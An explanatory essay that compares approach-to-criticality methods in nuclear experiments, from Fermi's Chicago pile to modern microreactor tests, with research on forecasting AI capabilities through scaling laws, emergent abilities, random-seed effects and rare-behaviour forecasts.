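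TU Dresden's instructions have students approach the critical point in small steps. The reactor's core is in two halves, each subcritical, and students raise the lower half towards the upper one. Before starting, they check that the control rods drop into the core on command. They then raise the lower half by 10 millimetres, measure the count rate with the control rods out and again with them in, and extrapolate both sets of readings to estimate the critical position. They update these estimates before each later move, which may cover at most half the remaining distance to the nearest estimated critical position and never more than 10 millimetres.

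The absolute cap is needed alongside the halving rule because the halving rule depends on the estimated critical point, and early estimates are the least accurate. In the rod example, the estimate after the first two readings was 22 inches and the rods were at 2. Moving them half the remaining distance, 10 inches, would have taken them to 12, with criticality only about an inch further on.

The students also use the two sets of readings to check that the reactor contains the right amount of fuel. With the halves fully joined, the reactor should be able to go critical with the rods out but not with them in. If extrapolating from the readings taken with the rods in shows that the core would go critical before the halves meet, there is too much fuel, and the students must shut the reactor down at once so that staff can remove some.

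Lab Manager's *'Criticality' Experiments Enhance Nuclear Safety, Security, and Effectiveness* describes the same approach in a research experiment that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory designed and carried out with Los Alamos in Nevada. The team began with a single layer of plutonium plates that they were certain would be subcritical, then added more layers by hand, counting neutrons after each one. Once the count reached a set level, they moved the stack to a machine that held it in two separate halves, and went to a control room. From there they slowly raised the lower half until it met the upper one, took a count and lowered it again. They added further layers only while the halves were apart. After each count they replotted the data and checked whether it still agreed with their predictions. They eventually held the assembly almost exactly at critical for an hour.

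Experimenters can't always stop exactly at critical, because material comes in pieces, and at some point even the smallest available piece would take the assembly slightly past k = 1. *K-eff vs Fraction of Critical Mass* (Hutchinson, Cutler and colleagues, 2014) describes how Los Alamos handles that last step. Operators use the latest points on the 1/M plot to predict k after the addition, and add the piece only if the prediction is within a limit. The results of five runs of a training experiment in 2012 and 2013 were as follows.

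| Run | Predicted k | Measured k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | 1.002 |
| 2 | 1.004 | 1.002 |
| 3 | 1.003 | 1.003 |
| 4 | 1.001 | 1.002 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The largest error was 0.003, and it was on the safe side. The prediction was too low in only one run, by 0.001.

People have time to react when an assembly is only slightly above critical. A small percentage of neutrons emerge with a delay after fission, and near k = 1 the reaction can't grow without them. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official report on the atomic bomb project (reproduced by Atomic Archive), says that when a control rod in the first reactor was one centimetre beyond its critical position, the reaction took about four hours to double. Further above critical, growth no longer depends on the delayed neutrons and becomes too fast to control.

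### Fermi's subcritical piles

The training experiments repeat something people already know how to do. Fermi's group in Chicago had a harder problem because nobody had ever built a reactor. In *Fermi on Chicago Pile-1*, Fermi recalls that the researchers built and tested thirty piles, all too small to sustain a reaction, before they planned the full-sized one.

Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, describes how these small piles worked. Each was a block of graphite containing a regular lattice of uranium or uranium oxide lumps, with a neutron source near the bottom. The number of neutrons fell exponentially with height. With a better combination and spacing of uranium and graphite, more neutrons caused fission and the fall was more gradual. Although these piles could never go critical, the physicists could use the rate of the fall to calculate k for an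 infinitely large lattice, which was the most important property of a pile that could.

They also changed one thing at a time. Pile 18 combined uranium oxide with one brand of graphite and gave a k of 1.032 for an infinite lattice. Pile 27 was identical except for its purer graphite, and gave 1.039, so they could attribute the difference of 0.007 to the graphite.

The group didn't have enough uranium metal to fill a pile, so they replaced four oxide layers in the middle of pile 29 with metal ones and compared the neutron counts above and below them with the counts in an all-oxide pile. Because pile 29 stood in a different place from pile 27, they first rebuilt pile 27 on the new site, as pile 28, and found that the location made no difference. The result for the metal lattice was 1.07.

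These results showed that a large enough pile would work, but not exactly how large it had to be. The final pile combined several lattices in an irregular shape, so the physicists had to estimate an average k and allow for neutron leakage. As they built, they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile each night, where neutrons made it radioactive, and measured its activity the next morning.

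The uranium was the neutron source, so the source grew with the pile. To allow for this, Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the foil's activity. The result would have stayed constant if k for an infinite lattice had been exactly 1. In a lattice that could go critical, it had to fall to zero at the critical size, like the inverse count on a 1/M plot.

| Layers completed | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ activity |
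|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

A straight line through the figures for layers 15 and 29 reaches zero at about layer 49. The line for layers 29 and 45 gives layer 52, and the line for layers 51 and 54 gives a point just short of layer 56, where Fermi placed the critical size. The curve was of the safe kind, since its early estimates all put the critical point at too low a layer. The group stopped at layer 57.

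The measurements were necessary because the predictions from the small piles had been slightly wrong. Fermi concluded that those experiments had underestimated k by about 0.003 or 0.004. Since k for the average lattice was only about 1.05, most of the margin above 1 went to making up for leakage, and a small error in k meant a large error in size. According to the official report, the pile went critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates had called for. Those estimates were cautious about whether the pile would work at all, so they erred in the wrong direction for anyone worried that it might go critical too soon. Builders who trusted them without taking measurements would have gone well past the critical size.

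Fermi's group also kept the pile subcritical during construction by inserting strips of cadmium, a strong neutron absorber, well before they reached the layer where they predicted it would go critical. Once a day they removed the strips, with precautions, to check how close the pile was to critical. Any one strip could keep the finished pile subcritical.

On the afternoon of December 1, 1942, the physicists Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson found that the reaction would sustain itself once the rods came out. Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success* recounts that they had agreed not to start it without Fermi, so they locked the rods in place and waited until the next day.

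Fermi's account lists several safety measures, although the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book mentions how few were visible that day. There were automatic control rods, a weighted rod that Zinn held back by a rope, and a squad ready to flood the pile with cadmium solution. In the morning the automatic rods slammed in because the group had set their trigger too low, and everyone went to lunch. The pile ran at about half a watt that afternoon. Ten days later the group raised it to 200 watts and went no higher because of the radiation outside the building.

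Engineers can now simulate a new reactor in detail, but they still make the first approach to criticality at almost no power. World Nuclear News' *First criticality for US microreactor under DOE programme* (2026) reports that Antares Nuclear took its Mark-0 reactor critical in Idaho in June 2026 to check key physics parameters of the design. By July 4, three more small reactors had gone critical under the Department of Energy's authorisation, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026). Westinghouse completed the same kind of test for its eVinci design in August, at the Nevada site where Los Alamos runs its critical experiments (World Nuclear News, *Criticality testing milestone for Westinghouse's eVinci reactor*, 2026). All these companies measured the critical point even though they had already calculated where it should be.

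### What the method depends on

The method works largely because its users know the physics. They know before taking any reading that the inverse count will reach zero if k reaches 1, because that follows from the sum of a geometric series. Without that knowledge, they couldn't tell from the seven readings in the rod example whether the curve would reach zero or level off. Pachocki's expectation of new abilities at lower losses is a weaker extrapolation because it has no comparable theory behind it.

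Because the signal diverges at the threshold itself, early errors shrink as engineers approach it. A stray background count or a badly placed detector can spoil an early estimate, but multiplied neutrons come to dominate the count. If the count rose at a steady rate instead, an early error could persist up to the critical point. The count also measures the danger directly, because the fissions that produce it are the same ones that would run away.

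Finally, experimenters can take small steps, repeat them and undo them. Fermi's group could add a layer, check the pile with the cadmium out, and put the cadmium back if they disliked the result. Each new layer was also much like the last, so the group could use readings from layers 51 and 54 to predict what would happen at layer 56. If they had switched to a different lattice at layer 55, the earlier readings would have followed a different curve from the later ones.

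## How well small models predict what larger ones can do

A falling pretraining loss is AI's closest equivalent to a rising neutron count. Developers can measure it in small models, and it changes smoothly as models grow. But unlike the neutron count, loss doesn't measure the danger directly. A developer worried about a particular ability has to forecast a larger model's loss and then work out what a model with that loss could do. Researchers forecast loss well but abilities much less well, and they have rarely tried to forecast dangerous ones.

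### The scaling law for loss

The standard scaling law is

loss = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the irreducible loss, which a larger model or more data can't remove because nobody can predict every next word with certainty. A/N<sup>a</sup> is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D<sup>b</sup> is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents a and b determine how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow. Researchers train many small models, measure their losses, and choose the values of E, A, B, a and b that fit best.

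Suppose E is 1.7 and a small model's size and data terms each add 0.6, giving a loss of 2.9. If both exponents are one third, a model a thousand times larger, trained on a thousand times as much text, has a tenth as much extra loss, for a total of 1.82. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, a rule that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) use in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, so the larger model needs a million times as much computing.

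Forecasts of this kind have been accurate over moderate distances. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a power law fitted to 221 training runs of up to 4 billion parameters predicted the losses of 23 larger runs with an average error of 1.34 percent. A more flexible formula reduced the error to 0.79 percent. In the same paper, a formula without E, fitted to another set of models, predicted a loss 0.50 too low for a model with 12 billion parameters. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted formulas to 400 runs and tested them on seven runs that used 1.7 to 5.4 times as much computing power. Two newer formulas did substantially better than the standard one.

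Very small models can also predict what larger ones will do, if researchers try enough training settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of 268 million, about eight times larger than the largest in the fit. The law was accurate only when they had tried 256 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each size, and with four combinations they could see no law.

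Further out, fits to equally good samples gave different predictions, mainly because their estimates of E differed. A fit can't determine E reliably until the loss curve has begun to flatten. The reactor operator who trusted the first two readings had a similar problem, but the next few readings fixed it while the reactor was still safely subcritical. An AI developer can get better readings only by training larger models, without knowing how close those models are to a dangerous ability.

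The formula also has no equivalent of k = 1, since the loss falls ever more slowly towards E and never reaches it. So even a perfect forecast of loss doesn't locate a danger point unless someone can tell what a model with a given loss is able to do.

### Why task scores are harder to predict

The best-known attempt to predict a large model's abilities from smaller ones concerned GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI reported methods with "very predictable behavior across multiple scales" and said that knowing a model's abilities before training could improve decisions about safety and deployment. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) quotes these statements. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI predicted some of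 GPT-4's task performance from models that had used a thousandth of the computing power. Those smaller models already had some success at the tasks, so OpenAI was extrapolating an existing improvement rather than predicting when one would begin.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a common two-step approach. Researchers use small models to predict a larger model's loss on a task's text, then use a second curve to convert that loss into a score. Any error in the predicted loss carries over into the score, and sometimes there is no usable second curve. In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, Marín (2025) tested two old families of models on multiple-choice mathematics questions. As the models in one family grew 240 times larger, their loss on the questions fell by 31 percent, but their accuracy stayed at 19 to 20 percent, below the 25 percent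 expected from guessing. On arithmetic, accuracy rose from 2.4 to 31 percent over the same range of sizes. Later models did learn to answer such mathematics questions, but a forecaster would have seen no sign of this in the older models' scores.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often scores improve predictably as loss falls. The tasks all came from well-known tests of language, knowledge and reasoning. Scores improved along a simple curve on 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or improved in a sudden burst. Researchers disagree about whether such bursts are real or result from the choice of metric.

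The 39 percent figure comes from harmless tasks, and Lourie, Hu and Cho say that better techniques may improve the result, so it doesn't estimate how many dangerous abilities developers could foresee. In one respect the figure may be too high, because they tested whether a curve fitted the results of existing models, which is easier than predicting how a larger model will perform.

The trends also changed with the experimental set-up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, improved steadily in one research group's models but went up and down in another's, although both groups had trained on the same body of text. Their methods differed in details such as the number of answer choices. A developer who finds a clean trend in one family of models therefore can't assume that it holds in another.

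Averaging over dozens of tasks gives clearer trends, as Schaeffer and colleagues note. These trends help a developer predict whether a larger model will be better in general, but they are less useful for predicting whether it could help someone work with pathogens, since good forecasts for fifty other abilities don't make up for failing to predict that one.

Schaeffer and colleagues also explain part of why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict, using five families of models and twelve tests. They started with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer when it could continue with any text. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of this probability tracked computing power closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90 percent of the questions. But a multiple-choice score also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong answers.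 The correct answer's share of the probability given to the listed options tracked computing power that closely for only 40 percent of the questions. Converting these shares into right-or-wrong marks weakened the relationship further.

Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2 percent and the most likely wrong answer 1 percent, while a larger model gives them 4 and 5 percent. The probability of the correct answer has doubled, but the larger model gets the question wrong. A forecaster would need to know how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale, as well as that of the correct one, to predict the larger model's score.

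### Choosing tests with less noise

Some tests measure models more reliably than others. A model's score can vary from one checkpoint (a copy saved during training) to the next. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model's training, its ARC Challenge scores spanned 1.7 percentage points. If two models' scores differ by less than that, their order may be due to chance.

Heineman and colleagues define a test's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Its noise is the standard deviation of a model's score over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the average. They used models of 60 to 750 million parameters, trained on different data, to predict which data would produce the better models at one billion parameters. Tests with a higher ratio of signal to noise gave the right order more often, and the ratio explained about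 63 percent of the variation between tests in how often they did so.

They also used models of up to 3.2 billion parameters to forecast a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 tests of knowledge, mathematics and code. The error was around 2 to 3 percent on four of the tests. Errors tended to be larger on noisier tests, although noise explained only about 43 percent of the variation in error. Averaging a model's scores over several checkpoints and dropping noisy parts of a test each improved the forecasts.

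All these tests are stand-ins for tests of dangerous tasks. If every small model fails a dangerous task, they all get the same score, and the test has no signal, however carefully researchers remove the noise.

### Forecasts from many public models

Fitting a scaling law usually means training a family of models, which few outsiders can afford. Ruan and colleagues instead collected scores for 77 public models from 21 families. Using principal component analysis, they found that three underlying dimensions accounted for about 97 percent of the variation in scores on standard tests, and that one general dimension accounted for nearly 80 percent. Within a family, a model's position on the general dimension rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing used to train it, though some families gained more ability than others from the same amount.

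Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. The curves predicted scores on tasks that other researchers had described as improving suddenly, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The team published its formulas in May 2024, before some of the test models existed, and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The predictions remained accurate for these models, which included one with 405 billion parameters, about 58 times as many as the 7-billion-parameter model that marked the cutoff for the original fit. In a separate test, the team predicted from the results of much weaker models how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps.

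This is impressive, partly because publishing the formulas in advance removed the chance to adjust them afterwards. But the predictions for the stronger models used those models' own scores on standard tests. Ruan and colleagues showed that developers can predict a good deal about a model's performance on harder tasks from these scores, which can save some testing once the model exists. To forecast performance before training, a developer must also predict the standard test scores from computing power. That relationship varies between model families and can change over time, as the 2024 speedup in Epoch AI's index suggests.

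### Fine-tuning as a forecast

Snell and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the available models do no better than guessing. They fine-tuned weak models, training them a little further on examples of the task, and found that these models began to succeed at a higher loss than untuned ones. Using more examples raised that loss further.

Snell and colleagues used checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model to fit a curve relating the loss at which success began to the number of fine-tuning examples. They extended the curve back to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which an untuned model would begin to succeed, then checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table gives the furthest successful forecast on each test, as a multiple of the computing power used to train the strongest checkpoint in the fit.

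| Test | What it measures | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | school mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

Of all the published methods, Snell and colleagues' looks most like an inverse multiplication plot, because they measure systems short of the threshold and extend a curve to find it. The two are alike only in form, since the inverse count has to reach zero at k = 1, whereas Snell and colleagues chose their curve because it fitted better than an alternative on the same four tests. They don't know why fine-tuning lets smaller models succeed. It might speed up a change that larger models go through anyway, or it might bring out abilities that the small model already has.

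The forecasts are also less precise than they sound. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, they forecast that models in Meta's Llama 2 family would begin to succeed at a loss about 0.15 below that of the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion, so a gap of 0.15 in loss can mean a model more than four times as large. Nobody could check this forecast, because Meta never released a Llama 2 model of that size.

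All five tests were stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and all the models were transformers trained in much the same way. Snell and colleagues warn that the method may not work for other architectures, or for agents that must combine many skills. A developer who used it on a dangerous task would also have to train models to do that task.

### When equal loss means equal ability

If models with the same loss always had the same abilities, developers could predict abilities by forecasting loss. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, changing one feature of training at a time, and found something close to this among models trained on the same data. Models that reached the same loss on that data also had nearly the same loss on the test questions. Model size and training settings made almost no difference to this relationship, and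 even the architecture had little effect. Changing the data shifted the whole curve relating the two losses, and even removing duplicates from a body of text shifted it slightly.

The loss on the test questions was each model's loss on the correct answer alone, which Schaeffer and colleagues found easy to predict. So the result supports the part of the forecast that was already reliable, but it is weaker evidence about final scores, which also depend on the wrong answers. However, Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that accuracy on several easy tests followed loss along a common trend in models of up to 134 million parameters, again with the data fixed.

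Developers seldom keep their data fixed, however, because better data is one of the main ways to improve a model. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models on text from the same sources, mixed in different proportions. With equal computing power, the two series scored differently on some tests. Ge and colleagues found that they could predict scores better by giving some tokens more weight than others when they calculated the loss, since the loss on a token that requires reasoning is a better measure of reasoning than the loss on a routine one. But they had to learn the weights from the scores of models that could already do some of each task, and no such scores exist for an ability that no model has yet.

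Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, show a model an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each step. A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise the crucial steps, so this measure can improve while the model's test score stays at the level of guessing. Among 18 reasoning models, a combination of such measures predicted the models' ranking on difficult tests with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text.

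They also forecast the final scores of one 7-billion-parameter model from checkpoints early in a single training run, when it had used about one-eighteenth of the final computing power. Over ten multiple-choice tests, forecasts from the new measure were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from computing power. The new measure did best on only five of the ten tests. On one easy science test, it was off by nearly five points, while the forecast from loss was almost exact. Patel and colleagues have not tested whether such forecasts work from small models to large ones, or on agents.

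### Rare behaviours in large numbers of requests

A different kind of forecast is about how the same model will behave in wider use. Suppose each request of a certain type has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer. A tester who sends 1,000 requests has about a 10 percent chance of seeing one. If users send 100,000, at least one harmful answer is almost certain.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each test request produces the harmful behaviour, even when no harmful answer appears. Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so they forecast how high the highest would be in a much larger sample. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. According to extreme value theory, the highest values in a large sample tend, under fairly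 general conditions, towards one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that for their scores this is the Gumbel distribution. In that case, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls along a nearly straight line when scores are high enough. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 requests, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86 percent of the time. Across all their sample sizes, their forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method.

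Unlike the others, these forecasts concern dangerous behaviour, but most of the experiments measured it indirectly. In those, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword and did not check whether anyone could use the model's instructions. The method also assumes that later users will make the same kinds of request as the testers. People who adapt their requests after each refusal could find a weakness that the test sample didn't contain. Nor can a developer use the effect of a hundredfold increase in requests to one model to predict the behaviour of a model with a hundred times the computing power.

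### Whether any signal has to change near a dangerous ability

The neutron count has to rise as k approaches 1, whether someone is adding fuel or withdrawing a control rod. An equivalent measurement for AI would have to change in a known way whenever a model came close to a dangerous ability, regardless of how the developer got it there. Pretraining loss doesn't meet this requirement because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing that loss, as Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o1 shows.

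A scaling law that included reinforcement learning might help. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) presents one for models of 20 to 680 million parameters. It predicts the results for each size from the others, and also for two new sizes, 32 and 410 million, with low errors. Both new sizes lie inside the range of the fit. Some of the open-weight models in Ivanov's sample have a trillion parameters, about 1,500 times as many as the largest model in this study.

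The forecasts of rare behaviour have the best theoretical support, but the theory describes the highest values in a larger sample from the same source. There is no theoretical reason to expect a line fitted to one model to hold for its successor. Patel and colleagues' measure is closer to what a developer would want, since it can rise before a model succeeds at a task. But there is no theory of how high it must be when a model starts to succeed, and no one has shown that it must rise before every kind of success.

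In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' study, one model's loss on the correct answers to ARC Challenge fell along a smooth, predictable curve throughout training, but its score never rose above chance. No one could have told from that curve alone how much further the loss had to fall before the score would improve.

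## Sudden capability gains: artefact of measurement, chance or real change

A capability jump is a gain in ability much larger than the trend in earlier or smaller models suggested. On some tests, for example, a series of small models all score no better than guessing, and then a slightly larger one does well. If dangerous abilities arrived this way, a developer could test a series of small models and get no warning.

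People who argue about sudden gains often confuse three claims. A gain is sharp if most of it comes within a small increase in model size, training or time. It is unpredicted if forecasters expected something else. It comes without an earlier sign if nothing measurable changed beforehand. Only a gain without an earlier sign would rule out the warning that the argument from critical mass needs.

A sharp gain can be predictable. In the control rod example, the neutron count rose from 192 to 500 a second over the last two inches, but by then several readings had given consistent estimates of the critical point.

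A gain can also be gradual and still surprise people. Epoch AI gives the best model of April 2024 a score of 127.3 on its Capabilities Index, only 1.5 points above GPT-4's score from 13 months earlier. A straight line through those two scores would have reached about 129 by November 2025, but the actual best score was 154. No single model accounts for the difference, as the leading score passed through 135, 142, 147 and 150 on the way. Two scores are too few to establish a reliable trend, and GPT-4 had itself been a big step. The 90 percent speedup that Epoch found comes from comparing longer periods.

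### The dispute over emergent abilities

Jason Wei and co-authors started the argument in 2022 with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. According to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), supporters of this view think a model must reach a certain size before it can learn a particular concept.

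*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) argues that the choice of metric creates the jump. Many tests give credit only when the whole answer is right, so scores can rise suddenly even when the underlying ability improves steadily.

Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model has the same probability of getting each one right, regardless of how it did on the others. If the grader gives credit only when all ten are right, the model's chance of credit is its accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

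| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

A plot of the middle column would show steady progress, while a plot of the last column would show almost none and then a sudden jump. Longer tasks exaggerate the effect. With fifty steps, a per-step accuracy of 0.9 gives a success rate of 0.5 percent, and 0.99 gives about 60 percent.

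This explains the shape of the curve, but the danger can still be real, because some harms need every step. Someone who gets only nine of the ten steps towards a working pathogen right has no pathogen, so the all-or-nothing score is the accurate measure of danger for harms of this kind. If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 0.9 to 0.99, its user's chance of success rises from about one in three to nine in ten.

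The metric argument is more useful as a source of warnings. If accuracy on each step rises long before the final score does, a developer can track it and predict the jump in the final score. This requires knowing the steps and being able to test each one separately. The forecast also has to be precise. For a ten-step task, a forecast of 0.9 accuracy per step, give or take 0.05, puts the chance of completing every step anywhere from 20 to 60 percent.

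Real steps also differ in difficulty. A model that can't do one of the ten steps will fail the whole task however good it is at the other nine, and its score will jump when it learns the missing one. If a user can tell when a step has failed and have the model retry it once, accuracy per step rises from 0.8 to 0.96, and the chance of completing all ten steps rises from 11 to 66 percent. A test that allows only one attempt at each step would miss this increase.

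Finer metrics smooth out many jumps, but Zhao and colleagues note that a few abilities still appear suddenly.

### Identical models that learn or fail by chance

Zhao and colleagues attribute the sudden gains to chance. Before training begins, a computer fills the network with random numbers and shuffles the training data. A number called the random seed determines both. Researchers usually train only one model at each size, so they can't tell whether a different seed would have changed the result.

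Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds. In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add numbers of 40 digits. At many model sizes, some models with the same design, data and settings could handle the longer sums, others mostly couldn't, and few fell in between. The share of models that succeeded grew with model size.

A gradual change in the odds that a model succeeds can therefore look like a jump. If a researcher follows one random seed across model sizes and it happens to move from the failing group to the successful one, the graph shows a jump. Another seed can give a nearly straight line. The most common result also jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of successful models rose more gradually.

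Zhao and colleagues then checked whether strict marking had created the two groups. They replaced it with a continuous measure based on the model's worst loss on any single part of the answer, and the groups remained. So the choice of metric can't fully explain the result, at least for these tasks.

Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change, at a much smaller size than the leap. Single-layer models never handled the longer sums, however wide they were, even though they were perfect on sums of the lengths they were trained on. With more depth, highly successful models suddenly appeared at three layers. The researchers call this the minimum capacity for the task. Supporters of Wei and co-authors are therefore right that some models are too small to learn a given task, but performance may leap at a size well above the one at which learning becomes possible.

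Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so the researchers approximated it with a model of half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the text, most of the models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10 percent, they split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 did about as well as guessing or better. A model three times larger consistently reached that level at 10 percent.

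The experiment reset two layers instead of training each model from scratch, and it tested a modest skill, answering in the right format. No one knows how much the abilities of the most advanced models depend on the random seed, because no one trains such a model 80 times with different seeds.

If dangerous abilities behave like this, small experiments could still give a warning through the share of models that learn them. But if one small model in ten learns a dangerous ability, a developer who trains five has a 59 percent chance of seeing it in none of them. The full-sized model, trained only once, then has a higher chance of learning it. Nuclear engineers don't have this problem with k, which is the same for any two assemblies with the same materials, shape and surroundings.

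### What changes inside the network

Zhao and colleagues compared finished models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) followed models through training to see what changed when an ability appeared. The study used Pythia, a public family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. It covered five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. The tasks were simple, such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers or working out which person in a sentence receives something.

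All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to continue the repeated sequence, but some smaller models never did. Larger models also learned earlier on average, although the timing varied between seeds.

The ability appeared quickly. The probability a model gave to the correct continuation stayed very small, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. For most of training, those copies were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Probability is a continuous measure, so strict scoring didn't produce this jump either.

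Baherwani and colleagues traced the leap to the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control which earlier words influence the next prediction. Before the leap, the relevant heads gave roughly equal weight to all the earlier numbers in the sequence. Afterwards, one concentrated on the number just before, and another on the number that the model had to copy. The researchers then gave 16 heads in the version saved before the leap the attention patterns from the version saved after it. This change alone closed most of the performance gap, so the earlier version must already have had nearly everything else it needed.

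An artificial task shows why models learn such patterns suddenly after a long delay. Each digit of the answer depended on three of 16 earlier digits, and a small transformer had to discover which three. Its loss stayed flat for long stretches, then dropped sharply each time it found the right digits for one part of the answer. When the researchers steered its attention towards the right digits, it learned almost at once. With 32 earlier digits and no help, models almost never learned the task within 10,000 steps unless the pattern was trivially simple. In all these cases, a flat score meant only that the model hadn't found the pattern yet, and an observer couldn't have told from the score whether it was about to find it.

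These results also suggest how abilities can jump while pretraining loss falls smoothly. Eric Michaud and co-authors proposed that a language model learns many separate skills, each abruptly and at a different time, and that the total looks smooth because there are so many. Baherwani and colleagues think their findings support this idea. If it is right, we can forecast the total well and still know little about when the model will learn any one skill.

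Baherwani and colleagues point out that all their language models had fewer than a billion parameters and that the abilities they studied were elementary. Helping someone attack a computer network takes many skills at once, and the jumps in some of them might average out. Or progress might be limited by the skill that develops most slowly, as in the ten-step task.

### Looking for an earlier sign

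Measurements inside the network might give warning of a sudden gain when scores don't. The attention experiment is encouraging because it shows that a model can be one small change away from an ability that its answers don't reveal. But the researchers could show this only by using attention patterns from a later copy of the model that already had the ability. In the artificial task, they also tracked how spread out each head's attention was, but for the two heads they examined, this fell sharply at the same time as the loss and so gave no warning.

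Other work that Baherwani and colleagues review has a similar limit. Catherine Olsson and co-authors linked a sudden improvement in how well models use earlier text to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Angelica Chen and co-authors found an abrupt change when attention heads in an older language model learned sentence structure. Sara Kangaslahti, Elan Rosenfeld and Naomi Saphra developed a way to find breakthroughs hidden in a smooth-looking loss curve, without knowing in advance which skills to look for. A developer could use this method to detect that a model has learned something new, but not to predict what it will learn next.

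The closest thing to a true early sign comes from a tiny network that Neel Nanda and co-authors described in 2023. It learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. At first it only memorised its examples, and much later it suddenly began to answer new ones correctly. The researchers worked out the algorithm it had learned and found they could measure that algorithm forming inside the network well before its answers to new examples improved.

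They had to understand the finished algorithm before they knew what to measure. A developer worried about an ability that no model has yet has no finished algorithm to study. Nor has anyone worked out, in comparable detail, how a large model writes an attack on a computer network. By contrast, people can use a neutron detector to get warning that an assembly is nearing criticality, even if they have never seen that particular assembly go critical.

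### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and didn't make it generally available. On Anthropic's internal version of the Capabilities Index, its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had followed a straight line that rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months of progress at that rate. Anthropic attributed the gain to the work of its staff but gave no details.

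Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days later and was only one point above the old trend line, within the usual error. This is good evidence that Anthropic's models had not all begun to improve faster. It is weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, which was still above the line even though a weaker model landed on it. Opus 4.7 also came out too soon for Mythos Preview to have helped much with its development, so it is a weak test of whether AI had started to speed up AI research.

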